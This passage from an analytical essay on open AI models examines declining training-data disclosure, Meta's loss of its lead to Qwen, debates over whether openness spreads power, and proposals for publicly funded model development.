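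The developer therefore has little control at first over a user who has saved a copy of the model, but gains more as the user's need for an upgrade grows. A user who can't wait has to accept the terms of whoever is still publishing good models. Fine-tuning can help an old model with a new subject or style, but it won't make a two-year-old model as capable as a current one.

### Continuing without the training data

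Outsiders need a model's training data, or at least a good description of the data, to rebuild the model or train a successor by the same method. Longpre and colleagues checked whether training data were available for the 2,875 leading models they examined by hand, and weighted the results by downloads.

| Training data | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
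| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded more models with undisclosed training data than models with available training data. Longpre and colleagues count models with available data as truly open source. This is a looser standard than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires the training code. None of Mozilla's sixteen notable releases met the Initiative's data requirement.

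The share of downloads with available training data may have fallen because people now download different kinds of models, even if developers are no more secretive than before. Models that sort or search text made up about 75% of downloads up to 2022 but 23% in 2025, and many of the older ones used public text. If training data had always been available for 90% of downloads of these models and 30% of all others, the overall share would have fallen from 75% to 44% without any developer changing its behaviour. How much each cause contributed is unknown, but either way, nobody outside the original developer could repeat the training for most of the models people now download.

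Published data are not enough to continue the work either. A competent programmer can fix a bug in Valkey on a laptop, but someone who removes a harmful source from a model's training data then has to pay for another training run to get a model trained without it.

### What happened when Meta slowed down

Meta's recent history is a rough test of what users do when a leading developer becomes less reliable. Its models were the most popular base for new derivatives in August 2024, but Qwen passed Llama in total downloads 13 months later. Meanwhile, Meta published fewer open models. Tan and colleagues cite a news report that Llama 4 would be the last of its family and Meta was turning to closed models, but Meta has since released another open model, Muse-Glimmer-30B.

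Leading in open models for a year did not give Meta control over Llama's users. Many kept using Llama, and others switched to Qwen without needing anyone's permission.

It is less clear that users left because Meta slowed down. Meta's share of new derivatives was already falling in late 2024, when it was still releasing Llama models regularly and Alibaba had just published Qwen2.5. A better rival could have drawn the same users away even if Meta had kept up that pace. The PyTorch study had TensorFlow as a comparison, but there is no model family similar to Llama whose developer kept releasing at the same pace.

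Downloads may also exaggerate how many people changed their minds. Qwen's total downloads passed Llama's in September 2025, but in Stack Overflow's survey that year, 12.5% of respondents who answered the question wanted to work with Llama and only 4.3% with Qwen. The survey covers programmers in general, many of whom never download a model, while a few companies and hobbyists who adapt models can account for a large share of downloads.

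Most users who left Llama went to another large company. Valkey's developers had continued developing Redis's code, but no community trained the next generation of Llama, although Nvidia and others built on it. In January 2026, according to Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's small models, had 6 million monthly downloads, compared with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 170,000 for a similar-sized OLMo model. Pythia and OLMo are released with their training data, but neither became the new standard, so users could choose a new leader only among developers that could pay for large training runs.

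### Whether openness spreads power

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, who study power in the technology industry, are the best-known critics of the idea that openness by itself spreads power over AI. According to Osborne, they argue that a company that releases a model or framework still has the chips, data, skilled staff and computing infrastructure needed to make the next one. It may even gain from the release, because outsiders adopt its tools, improve them for free and come to treat its technical choices as standard.

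The move from Meta to another large company is strong evidence for the first part. The claim about gains for the company is only partly right. Mark Zuckerberg expected wide use to make Llama better, and a leaked 2023 Google memo urged the company to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us". These statements are good evidence of motive but not of success. Meta kept much of its influence over PyTorch, whose code its staff knew best, but Llama lost its lead despite its popularity.

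Defenders of openness reply that people gain a great deal even if the same companies keep the data centres. Their most measurable evidence is prices. According to Mozilla, the price of running the cheapest model of about GPT-4's standard fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. In September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index of ability, at 60% of the price. Openness doesn't explain all of the 60-fold fall, because better chips and more efficient models account for some of it, and closed developers cut prices too. But several companies can host the same open model and undercut each other, which is impossible when one company has the only copy.

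Because of their low prices, open models bring in little revenue for the amount of use they get, so their developers need money from elsewhere, such as Alibaba's cloud business or Nvidia's chip sales. The low prices that benefit users may therefore limit the development of new base models to companies with another source of income.

Local use shows that openness can make a difference. The Māori broadcaster wrote a licence for its speech models that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, and no foreign provider can overrule it. Mozilla chose this and its other examples to make a case for openness, so they show that such projects are possible but not that they are common. Many organisations want this kind of independence. In a 2026 survey cited in Eclipse Foundation's *Open source has won. Now comes the hard part*, 55% gave avoiding dependence on one supplier as a main reason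 for using open-source software.

People also adapt models on a huge scale without asking permission, often for purposes the original developer would never have pursued. But they build on a small number of base models, mainly Qwen.

Osborne borrows a distinction between four meanings of "democratising" AI: opening up its use, its development, its profits or its governance. The data support the defenders on use and on one part of development, adapting existing models, but support the critics on profits and on decisions about what to train next. The critics' conclusion is too strong only if it implies that people who use a released model are as dependent as people who pay for access.

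### The case for public provision

Tan and colleagues conclude that governments and other public institutions should provide what open licences leave out. They want public money to fund running models, adapting them and supplying them with data, as well as training them. They also want institutions that answer to the public for how the models develop. Part of their argument is that a company running a popular service learns from millions of conversations where its model fails, while the users of an open model are scattered across many hosts that seldom share what they learn.

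There is some evidence that public computing can produce widely used models, but it is narrow. LAION, a non-profit, trained its models on public supercomputers, and its CLAP model had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B. But CLAP is a small model that matches sounds with text, and such models get automated downloads much more easily than large language models do.

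Language models are a harder case. Several European countries trained their own with public money, and Tan and colleagues admit that this spread computing power too thinly for anyone to train a leading model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, now has over 10 million hours of chip time, the same as running a thousand chips for nearly fourteen months. Tan and colleagues call its models so far "unremarkable" next to Qwen or DeepSeek. Switzerland released its public model, Apertus, with its data and training code, and a non-profit called the Public AI Inference Utility runs it for free on donated machines.

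One objection to a public programme is that companies already offer good models cheaply. Tan and colleagues answer that a company can withdraw its models at any time, citing the reported end of Llama and Alibaba's decision in April 2026 to stop free access to its Qwen Code tool. Llama is weak support for this argument, because users found a replacement within about a year. Finding one would be harder if Alibaba and the other large developers also stopped publishing, and a public programme could insure against that.

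Another objection is that public projects are slow and interest groups capture them. Tan and colleagues point to GPS and the physics laboratory CERN as successes, but neither had to keep up with commercial rivals that release better products every few months. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that publicly funded computing would help companies such as Meta, whose models would become cheaper to run. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that promote or receive such funding, including the Public AI Network.

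A public provider should face the same three questions as a company. A new government can cut the provider's budget, leaving users with a saved copy that slowly goes out of date. Tan and colleagues suggest making access for independent auditors a condition of public money. Governments could also require projects, even those too small to compete with Alibaba, to publish their training data and code, so that another group could continue the work if the funding stopped.
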